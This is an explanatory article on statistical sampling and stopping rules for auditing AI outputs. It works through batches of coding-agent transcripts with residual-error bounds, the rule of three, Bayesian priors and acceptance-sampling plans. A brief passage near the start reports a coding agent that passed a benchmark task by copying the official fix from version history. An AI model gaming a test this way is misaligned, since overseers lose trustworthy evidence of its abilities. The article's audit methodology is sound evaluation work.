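# Statistical stopping rules for auditing AI outputs with bounded residual error

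## What an audit by sampling can and cannot promise

An auditor uses a statistical stopping rule to decide, from the results so far, whether to keep checking a large body of work or stop. Statisticians developed most of these rules for checking factory goods, company accounts and documents in lawsuits. AI systems now raise the same problem because they produce code, labels and documents faster than anyone can read them. With a valid rule, an auditor can check part of the work and draw a conclusion about all of it, with a known risk of being wrong.

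A software company might use a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a loop until the task ends, on 2,000 tasks. Each run would leave an agent transcript, the record of the agent's messages, reasoning where available, tool calls and their results. One auditor would have to decide whether the company can use the work. At twenty minutes a transcript, reading everything would take 667 hours, about four months of full-time work, and twenty minutes is probably too little for long runs. Evaluation runs can take 100 million to 1 billion tokens (word fragments) per task, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026).

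Checking only the finished code would be quicker, but some faults appear only in the transcript. Mohl and colleagues describe a run in which the agent searched the project's version history, found the official fix for the bug it was meant to solve, and copied it, comments included. The code was fine, but the run was worthless as a test of whether the agent could fix bugs.

The 2,000 transcripts are the batch, the fixed set of outputs the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. An output is one unit of AI work that the auditor judges right or wrong as a whole, so a transcript with five faults counts as one wrong output. ("Applying the rules to agent transcripts" covers whether a single step or a whole task would make a better unit.) The auditor has to write down what counts as an error before reading any outputs. The error rate is the share of outputs in the batch that contain an error,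 before any correction.

The tolerance is the highest error rate the auditor will accept, and the auditor must choose it by judgment. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets for auditors of listed companies in the United States, suggests 5 percent or less where the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10 percent or more where other tests also provide evidence. Mohl and colleagues also plan around 5 percent and call the choice arbitrary. For code that goes into a product, 5 percent seems too high, so the auditor here will accept 1 percent, or 20 faulty transcripts in 2,000.

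### Estimating, bounding and finding

An auditor might want to estimate the error rate, show that it is below the tolerance, or confirm that the review has caught most of the errors. These goals are easy to confuse, and a sample that serves one can be useless for another.

Suppose the auditor reads 100 random transcripts and finds errors in 2. That gives a reasonable estimate of 2 percent, but it does not show that the rate is below 5 percent, because a batch with 6 percent errors would still yield two or fewer in such a sample about one time in twenty. Conversely, a large sample without a single error can establish that the rate is under 1 percent without showing whether it is 0.9 percent or zero. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the engineering handbook of the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for factory lots. It describes the method's main purpose as deciding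 whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, and treats estimating the lot's quality as a separate task.

Recall is the share of all errors in the batch that the review has found. It is harder to estimate because nobody knows the total, and a random sample contains few errors when errors are rare. If 1 percent of documents are relevant, a sample for measuring recall could need 38,500 documents on average, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). The 2,000 transcripts are too few for such a sample, and with only 20 faulty ones, an auditor would have to read nearly all of them to estimate recall to within five points.

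Mohl and colleagues separate three similar questions when they calculate how many transcripts to grade: whether a benchmark's rate of flaws is acceptably low, what that rate is, and how often a scanner catches the flaws that human graders confirm. (A scanner is an AI model prompted to search transcripts for a defined kind of problem.) Answering each question takes more data than answering the one before.

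### From recall to the errors that remain

Let the batch hold N outputs, M of them with errors, so that the error rate is p = M/N. A review with recall R finds R × M of the faulty outputs. If the auditor corrects all of those and breaks nothing in the process, (1 − R) × M remain. The residual error rate r, the share of outputs that still contain an error after the audit and its corrections, is therefore

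r = (1 − R) × p.

Recall can be poor while r is small. If 20 of the 2,000 transcripts are faulty, a review that finds 5 of them has a recall of 25 percent. The 15 errors it leaves, 0.75 percent of the batch, are within the tolerance, but so were the original 20. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) makes the same criticism of elusion, a statistic lawyers use for the share of relevant documents among those a review has left out. If 1 percent of a collection is relevant, a review that finds nothing has an elusion of 1 percent, and lawyers commonly present figures that low as evidence of good work.

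Now suppose the agent did badly and 600 transcripts are faulty. A review that finds 540 of them has a recall of 90 percent but misses 60. If the company repairs the 540, the residual error rate is 3 percent, three times the tolerance. If it discards them instead, the 60 errors are among only 1,460 transcripts, and the rate is 4.1 percent.

Rearranging the formula gives R = 1 − r/p, so even a tight bound on missed items can guarantee little about recall. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) consider a collection in which 1 percent of items are relevant. If an audit certifies that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5 percent of the collection, it guarantees only that recall is at least 50 percent.

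Whether residual error or recall matters more depends on the harm. Someone deciding whether to ship the code should mostly care about the errors left in it. But if the goal is to trace every run in which the agent exposed a password, recall is what matters, and finding 5 out of 20 such runs is a failure however low the residual error rate is.

### Why the selection has to be random

Each transcript in the batch already contains an error or does not, so in the version of their method for a fixed collection, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use probability only to describe the choice of sample. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on any assumption about how the agent fails. The errors may be bizarre, or may all be in one part of the codebase, and the calculation stays the same as long as every set of transcripts of the chosen size had an equal chance of selection.

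Say the batch holds 21 faulty transcripts, one more than the tolerance allows, and the auditor reads 300 at random. To escape notice altogether, all 21 must fall among the 1,700 that nobody reads. The chance of that is

(1700/2000) × (1699/1999) × … × (1680/1980) ≈ 0.032,

with one factor for each faulty transcript. No such figure exists for a sample that the auditor picked by feel. PCAOB's sampling standard requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected, and it accepts "haphazard" picking alongside random selection. That may do for an accountant who combines the sample with other evidence. It supplies no probabilities to multiply.

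Most auditors would rather read the transcripts that look risky, which is the better way to find errors. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. But such a search does not by itself bound the residual error. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the companion standard on evidence, testing items because they are suspicious or prone to error does not count as audit sampling, and the auditor may not project the results to the whole population.

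Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a general form of this rule by comparing two batches that look the same to the auditor. Suppose a scanner flags 200 of the 2,000 transcripts, and the auditor reads all 200 and repairs the 30 that contain errors. Two batches could have identical flagged transcripts, while the other 1,800 are all sound in one batch and all faulty in the other. The auditor must report the same bound for both. A bound that holds for both has to allow for 1,800 errors, or 90 percent of the batch, which makes it uninformative.

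Finding that the 200 most suspicious transcripts are nearly clean suggests that the rest are cleaner still only if the scanner ranks well on this batch. Evidence that it does must come from transcripts it did not flag. Good ranking is not a safe assumption. Mohl and colleagues gave two models the same instructions for spotting broken tools in transcripts. The scanner built on GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 74 percent of the cases and the one built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17 percent, though both estimates are based on only ten confirmed cases.

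Human searchers also misjudge their own coverage. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched the documents on a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant ones. Across 51 requests, they had found an average of 20 percent of the relevant documents. Of the documents they retrieved, 79 percent were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake a high hit rate for high recall. An auditor who keeps finding errors in flagged transcripts could easily make the same mistake. The auditor can guard against it by also checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, and "Using AI scores to decide what people check" explains how to combine the two.

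A random sample supports conclusions only about the set it came from. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post for legal-discovery specialists, quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which one review's recall was measured in two ways. It was 100 percent based on a sample of the documents that the software had discarded unread, but 64 percent based on a random sample of the entire collection. Human reviewers had wrongly marked relevant documents as irrelevant, and the first sample could not include those documents because it was drawn only from the unread ones.

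The same limit applies over time. If the company updates the agent next week and runs it on new tasks, this week's audit gives no bound on errors in the new transcripts. A bigger sample from this week would not help. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems' compliance with rules, points out that more transcripts from the same source only narrow the uncertainty about that source.

### What 95 percent confidence means

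The confidence level is the minimum probability, over the random choice of sample, that the procedure does not pass a batch it should fail. Suppose an auditor reads 300 random transcripts and passes the batch only if none contains an error. If 1,000 auditors did this with the same batch, and it had 21 faulty transcripts, about 32 of them would draw a clean sample and pass it. Fewer would pass it if it had more faulty transcripts. The rule therefore wrongly passes a batch at most 3.2 percent of the time, which meets the 95 percent confidence level.

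When all 300 sampled outputs are clean, the 95 percent describes the procedure over repeated samples, not the probability that this batch is good. This follows the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition of a confidence interval, which *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* quotes. One particular interval either contains the true value or does not. To attach a probability to it, the auditor needs a prior distribution, an assumption about which values were plausible beforehand, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains. Reading the percentage as the probability for a single interval is a persistent mistake, and a systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found a version of it presented as correct in a 1999 study.

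The probability that a passing batch is bad depends heavily on the prior, which is how often the agent produces bad batches. Suppose a poor agent produces 1,000 batches, 900 with 21 faulty transcripts each and 100 with none. The rule passes all 100 clean batches and about 29 of the bad ones, so 22 percent of the passing batches are bad. If a better agent produces 900 clean batches and 100 bad ones, the same rule at the same confidence level passes all 900 clean batches and about 3 bad ones, so only about one in 300 passing batches is bad.

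The confidence level also does not cover the risk of failing a good batch. A batch with 10 faulty transcripts, half of what the tolerance allows, passes under this rule only about one time in five. If a batch fails, the auditor has therefore shown neither that it is good nor that it is bad. The PCAOB's sampling standard treats mistakes of this kind as a matter of efficiency, since they ordinarily lead to more checking and then to the right answer. A plan's operating characteristic curve, explained in "Accepting or rejecting whole batches", plots the chance of passing at every error rate.

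All these figures depend on the auditor recognising an error when they read it. Accountants classify the risk of missing one as "nonsampling risk", and it would remain even if the auditor read all 2,000 transcripts. "Reviewers who miss errors" discusses this risk.

### Where the rules come from

Acceptance sampling was designed for deciding whether to accept or reject a whole batch when testing every item would destroy them all. The statisticians Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised it, and the US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War. Sequential testing involves testing items one at a time and deciding after each whether there is enough evidence to stop. *Sequential Audit Sampling with Statistical Guarantees* (Kato and Nakagawa, 2026) adapts it to audits of a finite set of records with a fixed tolerance. In technology-assisted review (TAR), a model ranks documents and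 people read from the top, and litigants use it when they need to know whether they have found enough of the relevant documents to stop. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) set out to provide valid statistical guarantees for the common one-phase form of TAR, which most stopping rules for that form lacked at the time.

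## Samples in which no error is found

Under the simplest stopping rule, the auditor chooses the number of checks in advance and passes the batch only if none of them finds an error. In the examples above, the auditor followed this rule and found no errors in 300 transcripts. The auditor can use the same calculation to find the number of checks needed for any tolerance and to decide what to do if a check finds an error.

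### The sample size and the rule of three

Suppose a share p of outputs is wrong, and there are so many outputs that taking a few away leaves p unchanged. One random check comes back clean with probability 1 − p, and n checks all come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants that probability to be at most 5 percent when p is as high as the tolerance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for n gives

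n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. For a tolerance of 5 percent the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 clean checks.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so n is roughly 3/p. Conversely, n clean checks show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, gives formulas that election officials can use with a pocket calculator, and it explains the rule intuitively. If the error rate is as high as you fear, a sample large enough to contain three bad items on average will contain at least one about 95 percent of the time. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90 percent confidence and 4.6 for 99 percent.

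The rule is well known in medicine, where Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. AI evaluators have the same problem when a test finds no harmful answers. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts has a rate of harm below 0.57 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But a model that does harm once in a thousand prompts would give no harmful answers in a 313-prompt test 73 percent of the time.

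Sometimes an auditor wants separate bounds for several kinds of error, all of which must hold at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the 5 percent risk among them. With five kinds of error, each gets a 1 percent risk, and showing that each occurs in under 1 percent of outputs takes 459 clean checks instead of 299.

As before, these figures assume that the reviewer notices every error. ASTM's (2023) standard for samples with no faulty items allows a correction for misjudged items only if the auditor has reliable figures for how often that happens. "Reviewers who miss errors" gives such a correction.

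### A batch of 2,000

An auditor doesn't read the same transcript twice, so every clean reading slightly raises the share of faulty transcripts among those left. If M of the N transcripts are faulty, n readings all come back clean with probability

If M of N outputs contain an error and an auditor draws n of the N at random without replacement, the probability that the sample contains no erroneous output is (N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

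This is the hypergeometric distribution's probability of drawing no faulty items. A computer can find the smallest n that brings it down to 5 percent, or the auditor can use the formula that Aslam and colleagues recommend:

n = (N − (M − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/M)), rounded up.

They prove that the result is never too small, and in their tests it was at most one too large. For N = 2,000 and M = 20, the result is 276.9, which rounds up to 277 transcripts.

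| Tolerance | Clean checks, unlimited supply | Batch of 20,000 | Batch of 2,000 | Reading time for the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59 | 58 | 19 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 296 | 277 | 92 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,781 | 1,553 | 518 hours |

At a tolerance of 5 percent, the size of the batch hardly matters. Even after 57 clean readings, the 100 faulty transcripts would make up only 5.15 percent of the unread ones, so the chance of drawing a faulty one is almost the same on the last draw as on the first. Aslam and colleagues compare this to well-mixed sand with a few black grains in it, where a handful is enough to find one whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach.

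At 0.1 percent, 2 of the 2,000 transcripts would be faulty. The chance that the auditor misses a given one is roughly the unread share of the batch, so the chance of missing both is roughly the square of that share. To bring that chance down to 5 percent, the auditor has to read about 78 percent of the batch, leaving 22 percent unread. To show with 95 percent confidence that the batch contains no faulty transcript at all, the auditor would have to read 1,900 transcripts.

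Aslam and colleagues also criticise rules that prescribe a fixed percentage, such as California's requirement to audit 1 percent of the vote. One percent of this batch is 20 transcripts, and if all 20 are clean the error rate could still be nearly 14 percent.

A clean sample of the size given in the table rules out an error rate equal to the tolerance, as well as any higher rate. An auditor who will accept up to 20 faulty transcripts only has to rule out 21 or more, which takes 265 clean readings. The comparisons below use the slightly stricter figure of 277.

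### When the sample contains an error

Suppose the auditor finds k errors in n checks. The standard upper bound on the error rate, due to Clopper and Pearson, is the rate U at which a sample would contain k errors or fewer with a probability of exactly 5 percent:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checks out of n. With no errors this reduces to U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the earlier formula rearranged. Statisticians call the bound exact because, as Scholz (2007) explains, its minimum probability of covering the true value equals the stated confidence level. It does not rely on a bell-curve approximation, which fails when errors are few. The bound can be very wide in small samples. In a worked example from NIST, 4 faulty items out of 20 put the true rate anywhere between 7.1 and 40.1 percent, at 90 percent confidence.

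Finding one error in 59 checks raises the upper bound on the error rate from 5 percent to 7.8 percent. To show that the rate is below 5 percent while allowing one error, the auditor would have had to plan 93 checks. For the 2,000 transcripts and a tolerance of 1 percent, allowing one error raises the sample from 277 to 431, which adds 51 hours of reading. The section "Accepting or rejecting whole batches" covers plans that allow errors.

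An error found in the sample is evidence about the transcripts nobody has read, so the auditor cannot correct it and then treat the sample as clean. If all 277 sampled transcripts are clean, at most 19 transcripts in the batch are faulty, at 95 percent confidence. If one of the 277 is faulty, the limit is 32. Correcting that transcript lowers the limit only to 31, which is still well over the tolerance.

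Ignoring corrected errors raises the chance of passing a bad batch. If 5 percent of a very large batch is wrong, a sample of 59 will be clean 4.8 percent of the time, which is within the 5 percent risk the rule allows. An auditor who overlooks one corrected error will pass the same batch 20 percent of the time, and one who overlooks every corrected error will always pass it.

Starting again with a fresh sample does not solve the problem either. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe a test of the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the software failed less than once in a thousand demands required 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. One proposal was that after a failure the engineers should fix the fault and repeat the same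 test. Littlewood and Wright point out that this ignores the evidence from the failure, although it seems cautious because it also ignores the earlier successes. Even if nobody fixed anything, a system allowed enough attempts would eventually pass. With samples of 59 and an error rate of 5 percent, the chance of passing at least once exceeds 50 percent by the fourteenth attempt. Counting the failure raises the total number of demands the reactor software needs from 4,603 to 6,636, even assuming the fix introduced no new fault.

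If an auditor plans 59 checks but is willing to extend the audit to 93, the number that allows for one error, after finding one, the chance of passing a batch with 5 percent errors exceeds the promised 5 percent. Such a batch can pass with 59 clean checks, which has a probability of 4.8 percent, or with one error in the first 59 and none in the next 34, which has a probability of 2.6 percent. The total is about 7.5 percent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the zero-error bound to audit a detector of AI-written text, therefore fixes the audit's size before anyone sees a result. If the decision to stop depends on what the auditor finds, the audit needs a sequential method.

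### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian auditor begins with a prior distribution and updates it with the results, and can then state a probability for the error rate itself. Under a uniform prior, every error rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely at the start. After n clean checks, the probability that the rate is below t is

1 − (1 − t)^(n + 1).

For 95 percent probability, this takes 58, 298 or 2,994 checks, one fewer in each case than the earlier formula. Of the two claims, only the Bayesian one is about this particular batch, and its reliability depends on the prior.

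The uniform prior puts half the probability on error rates above 50 percent, which hardly anyone would believe of a working coding agent. Other priors that statisticians regard as uninformative give different answers. With the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 100 percent, about 190 clean checks are enough for a tolerance of 1 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) concludes that an analysis of this kind can't be called objective when there are no errors in the data, and that people should base the prior on what they know.

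Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the risk below 1.8 percent. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, and a prior based on that record lowers the bound to 0.11 percent. An auditor with a long record of similar batches from the same coding agent could save a lot of reading this way. But if the company has just changed the coding agent, the record may no longer apply, and a clean sample that small would do little to reveal this.

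The Bayesian calculation also depends only on how many checks the auditor made and how many errors they found. With a uniform prior, one error in 92 checks gives a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 5 percent, whether the auditor planned 92 checks or extended a smaller sample after finding the error. Extending the sample still gives a batch with exactly 5 percent errors extra chances to pass, and the auditor is relying on the prior to reflect how common such batches are.

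The uniform prior also gives the probability that all the unread transcripts are sound. If the auditor has read 277 transcripts and found no errors, that probability is 278/2001, or 14 percent. The audit is good evidence that the error rate is low, but at least one of the unread transcripts is probably faulty.

An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the same sample sizes and warns that "a bound is not a measurement". Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave an upper bound on the rate of false alarms. Using that seemingly cautious bound as the actual rate implied a 1.8 percent chance that the baby was ill, lower than the 5.3 percent implied by their own estimate of the rate.

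### The same number of checks on longer documents

Batch size had little effect at a tolerance of 5 percent because the number of faulty outputs grew with the batch. It matters much more if the number of errors stays the same as the material grows. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) studied this case for AI-written documents that a reviewer accepts after checking a few of the claims.

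In their model, a document contains n claims, and it is either entirely correct or has f false or unsupported ones. The reviewer checks b claims at random and passes the document if all are correct. A bad document passes with probability

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

which is the finite-batch formula again. If p is the prior probability that a document is good, the probability that a document is good once it has passed is

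p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on documents of 10 to 80 claims, assembled from two collections of fact-checked statements, FEVEROUS and FEVER. For each setting they built 1,000 good documents and 1,000 bad ones and simulated 20 reviews of each. When the reviewer checked 5 claims and each bad document contained 2 false ones, bad documents passed 22 percent of the time if they had 10 claims and 88 percent of the time if they had 80. A pass raised the probability that a document was good from 50 to 82 percent for documents of 10 claims, but only to 53 percent for documents of 80.

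To keep that probability at 80 percent or more, the reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. When false claims made up a constant fifth of the document, the probability after a pass fell much less, from 82 to 76 percent.

The experiment confirms the arithmetic more than it tests how people review AI writing. No AI wrote the documents and the simulated reviewer never made a mistake, so the results had to follow the formula. The number of checks an auditor needs depends on how they state the tolerance. Showing that at most 1 percent of claims are wrong takes about 300 checks however long the document is, but the number needed to show that no claim is wrong grows with the document's length.

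### Are better models harder to audit?

Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that "better models are harder to audit" and proves limits on what any auditor can learn when errors are rare. But the theorems concern calibration error, not the error rate. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time.

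Estimating that gap is hard because it can differ at every level of confidence, and the auditor needs enough checked answers at each. Wang shows that with m checked answers and an error rate of ε, no method can reliably get the uncertainty much below

(L × ε / m)^(1/3),

where L limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many checked answers. For an ordinary error rate it takes four times as many. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 0.028 for calibration and 0.006 for accuracy.

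Wang also finds a threshold near m × ε = 1. Below it, the auditor would expect to see fewer than one error, and no method can detect a calibration error as large as the error rate. The rule of three similarly requires enough checks to expect three errors if the error rate equals the tolerance, but it takes far fewer checks than a full measurement of calibration. If ε is 1 percent and L is 1, estimating calibration error to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 checked answers, while showing that the error rate is below 1 percent takes 299 clean checks.

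A better agent's error rate is easier to audit as long as the tolerance stays the same. The auditor needs 277 clean readings from the 2,000 transcripts whether the agent is good or bad, and a good agent is more likely to produce them. With 2 faulty transcripts in the batch instead of 10, the chance that all 277 are clean rises from about 22 to 74 percent. The audit takes more work if the auditor demands a lower error rate because the agent is better. A tolerance ten times stricter requires about ten times as many checks, as long as the sample remains a small fraction of the batch.

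## Accepting or rejecting whole batches

The zero-error rule accepts a batch of 2,000 transcripts only if a sample of 277 has no faulty ones. It rejects a batch with 10 faulty transcripts almost four times in five, even though the tolerance allows 20. An auditor who wants to accept more of the good batches can read a larger sample and allow a few errors in it.

Quality engineers write such a sampling plan as (n, c). The auditor checks n outputs at random, accepts the batch if at most c of them contain an error, and rejects it otherwise. The zero-error rule is the plan (277, 0).

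### The operating characteristic curve

If M of the N outputs in a batch contain an error, the batch passes with probability

P = Σ (from k = 0 to c) C(M, k) × C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n).

Each term is the chance that the sample contains exactly k faulty outputs. The operating characteristic curve plots P against the error rate M/N. If the auditor read the whole batch and made no mistakes, the curve would stay at 100 percent up to the tolerance and then drop straight to zero. With a sample, the curve slopes down gradually, and a larger sample makes it steeper.

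Engineers usually choose a plan by fixing two points on this curve. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines both. The acceptable quality level (AQL) is an error rate low enough that the producer wants the batch to pass, and the producer's risk is the chance that such a batch fails. The lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) is an error rate too high for the customer, and the consumer's risk is the chance that such a batch passes. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the customary values as 5 percent for the producer's risk and 10 percent for the consumer's.

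The auditor's tolerance of 1 percent is an LTPD, and 95 percent confidence means a consumer's risk of at most 5 percent. The zero-error rule fixes only that point on the curve and does not control the producer's risk. For each value of c, the table gives the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk within 5 percent, along with the chance that batches of different quality will pass.

| Plan (n, c) | Reading time | 2 faulty | 5 faulty | 10 faulty | 20 faulty |
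|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (277, 0) | 92 hours | 74% | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| (431, 1) | 144 hours | 95% | 71% | 33% | 5% |
| (564, 2) | 188 hours | 100% | 86% | 43% | 5% |
| (686, 3) | 229 hours | 100% | 95% | 53% | 5% |

### The price of accepting only clean samples

All four plans give the same protection against a batch with 20 faulty transcripts, although the zero-error plan sounds stricter. The zero-error plan is the weakest against worse batches. A batch with 40 faulty transcripts would pass about one time in 400 under (277, 0), and less than one time in 10,000 under (686, 3).

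SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* attributes the popularity of zero-error plans partly to fear of lawsuits. Carmakers and drug companies want no record of having accepted a batch after finding a faulty item in it. The page's main criticism is that people take a clean sample to mean a perfect batch. The real advantage of these plans is that they need smaller samples, but they also reject more good batches.

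Whether the smaller sample saves work depends on what happens to the batches that fail. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, who developed the method at the Bell telephone company, assumed that someone would check every remaining item in a rejected batch. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), they compared plans for batches of 1,000 items from a process with 0.45 percent defects. Each plan gave a batch with 3 percent defects a 10 percent chance of passing. With c = 0, the sample was only 75 items, but 29 percent of batches failed, so inspectors checked an average of 340 items per batch. With c = 2, the sample was 170 items, but only 4 percent of batches failed, and the average fell to 205. Allowing more errors than that raised the average again, because the samples grew and there were hardly any failures left to prevent.

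The same happens with the transcripts. If a typical batch has 2 faulty transcripts and the company reads rejected batches in full, (277, 0) takes an average of 721 readings per batch and (431, 1) takes 504. If a typical batch has 5, those plans average 1,183 and 893 readings, and (686, 3) averages 752. An auditor who expects good work should therefore usually allow an error or two. The zero-error plan suits an auditor who is nearly certain that the batch is clean, or who loses little by rejecting it.

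An auditor can also split the sample in two, which is called double sampling. A good enough first sample passes the batch, a bad enough one fails it, and a result in between calls for a second sample. The improvised extension in the previous section raised the risk from 5 to 7.5 percent. Double sampling avoids this because the auditor fixes both sample sizes beforehand and includes both ways of passing when calculating the risk. For the 2,000 transcripts, the auditor could read 300 and pass the batch if all are clean, read another 204 if one is faulty, and reject the batch if two or more are. The second sample would have to be entirely clean for the batch to pass. If 20 of the 2,000 transcripts are faulty, the batch has a 3.8 percent chance of passing on the first sample and a 1.2 percent chance of passing on the second, for a total of 5.0 percent. A batch with 2 faulty transcripts passes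 95 percent of the time, as under (431, 1), but the auditor reads 352 transcripts on average instead of 431.

According to Dodge and Romig, double sampling usually saves more than 10 percent and sometimes as much as 50 percent. They also observed that people like it because it seems to give a batch a second chance. Checking outputs one at a time takes the same idea further, as "Sequential tests with boundaries fixed in advance" explains.

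### Correcting the rejected batches

Dodge and Romig's procedure, known as rectifying inspection, also supports a guarantee about quality over many batches. Inspectors correct every error they find, whether in a sample or in a rejected batch, so errors can remain only in the unread parts of accepted batches.

Suppose the agent makes errors in a share p of its transcripts, batch after batch. The N − n transcripts outside the sample contain p × (N − n) errors on average. If the batch passes, which happens with probability P, those errors remain. If it fails, none do. Dividing by the size of the batch gives the average outgoing quality, which is the long-run average of the residual error rate:

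AOQ = P × p × (N − n) / N.

The average number of outputs that someone has to read is

n + (1 − P) × (N − n).

For batches of 2,000 and the plan (100, 1), these formulas give the following results.

| Agent's error rate | Batches that pass | Average residual error rate | Average number read per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% | 0.43% | 271 |
| 1% | 74% | 0.70% | 602 |
| 1.6% | 52% | 0.80% | 1,006 |
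| 4% | 9% | 0.33% | 1,834 |

As the agent makes more errors, the average residual error rate first rises, then falls because more batches fail and people correct them. Its maximum is the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL), here about 0.8 percent. The long-run average cannot exceed that figure, however bad the agent is, provided the company reads the rejected batches and the readers miss nothing. Dodge and Romig made the second assumption explicitly, but it is hard to meet when people read 1,900 transcripts in a row.

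The AOQL does not limit the errors in any particular batch. Under the same plan, a batch with 76 faulty transcripts, or 3.8 percent, still passes about one time in ten. If the agent's error rate is 4 percent, 9 batches in 100 pass with about 76 errors left in each and the other 91 end up with none, which averages to 0.33 percent even though no batch has an error rate close to that.

Limiting the long-run average error rate takes much less sampling than limiting the error rate in each batch. The plan (36, 0) is enough to keep the average at or below 1 percent, while applying the same limit to each batch at 95 percent confidence takes (277, 0). With 36 checks, a batch with 1 percent errors passes 70 percent of the time, and a batch with 6 percent errors passes about 10 percent of the time.

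Dodge and Romig recommended the AOQL for goods from different batches that are mixed in a common storeroom, and a limit on each batch for shipments that stay together. Labels that a company pools into one training set are like the goods in the storeroom. The 2,000 transcripts are a single delivery that the company will either use or reject, so the auditor needs the limit on the batch.

Dodge and Romig also found that the long-run average rarely exceeded half the AOQL. Checking rejected batches in full cost so much that factories looked for the cause of the defects and removed it. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post for software engineers, similarly recommends that if 3 of 50 sampled code changes are defective, people should review the rest of the batch and the same workflow's recent output.

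### Standards for a series and for a single batch

The best-known sampling tables come from the US military. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) trace them from a 1950 compromise between wartime army and navy schemes to the international standard ISO 2859, first published in 1974. Two parts of ISO 2859 are relevant here, and an auditor who uses the wrong one will get far less protection than expected.

The first part, ISO 2859-1, is for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. The current edition is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). ISO lists maintenance records and administrative procedures among its uses, alongside manufactured goods. Users choose a sampling plan by its AQL, which in this standard is the worst long-run average quality that still counts as satisfactory.

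The U.S. Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the forerunner of ISO 2859-1, prescribes (125, 3) as the normal plan for a batch of 2,000 and an AQL of 1 percent. Under that plan, a batch with 1 percent errors passes 97 percent of the time, but the auditor of the transcripts wants such a batch to pass at most 5 percent of the time. Someone who used the tolerance as the AQL would read 125 transcripts instead of 277, and even a batch with 5 percent errors would have more than a one in ten chance of passing.

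The standard makes up for this leniency with rules for switching between plans. The Department of Defense starts with normal inspection and moves to a tightened plan once two of any five or fewer consecutive batches have failed. For the batch of 2,000, the tightened plan allows 2 errors in a sample of 125, while the normal plan allows 3. Normal inspection resumes after five batches in a row pass. If a total of five batches fail under the tightened plan, acceptance stops until the producer has fixed the process. A steady producer can qualify for smaller samples after ten passes in a row with few errors.

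Suppose an agent that makes errors in 4 percent of its transcripts delivers a batch every week. Each batch has about a 26 percent chance of passing under the normal plan and a 12 percent chance under the tightened one, so the company would probably tighten inspection within a few weeks and stop accepting the agent's work soon after. But the first batch still has about a 26 percent chance of passing, and the switching rules never apply if there is only one batch.

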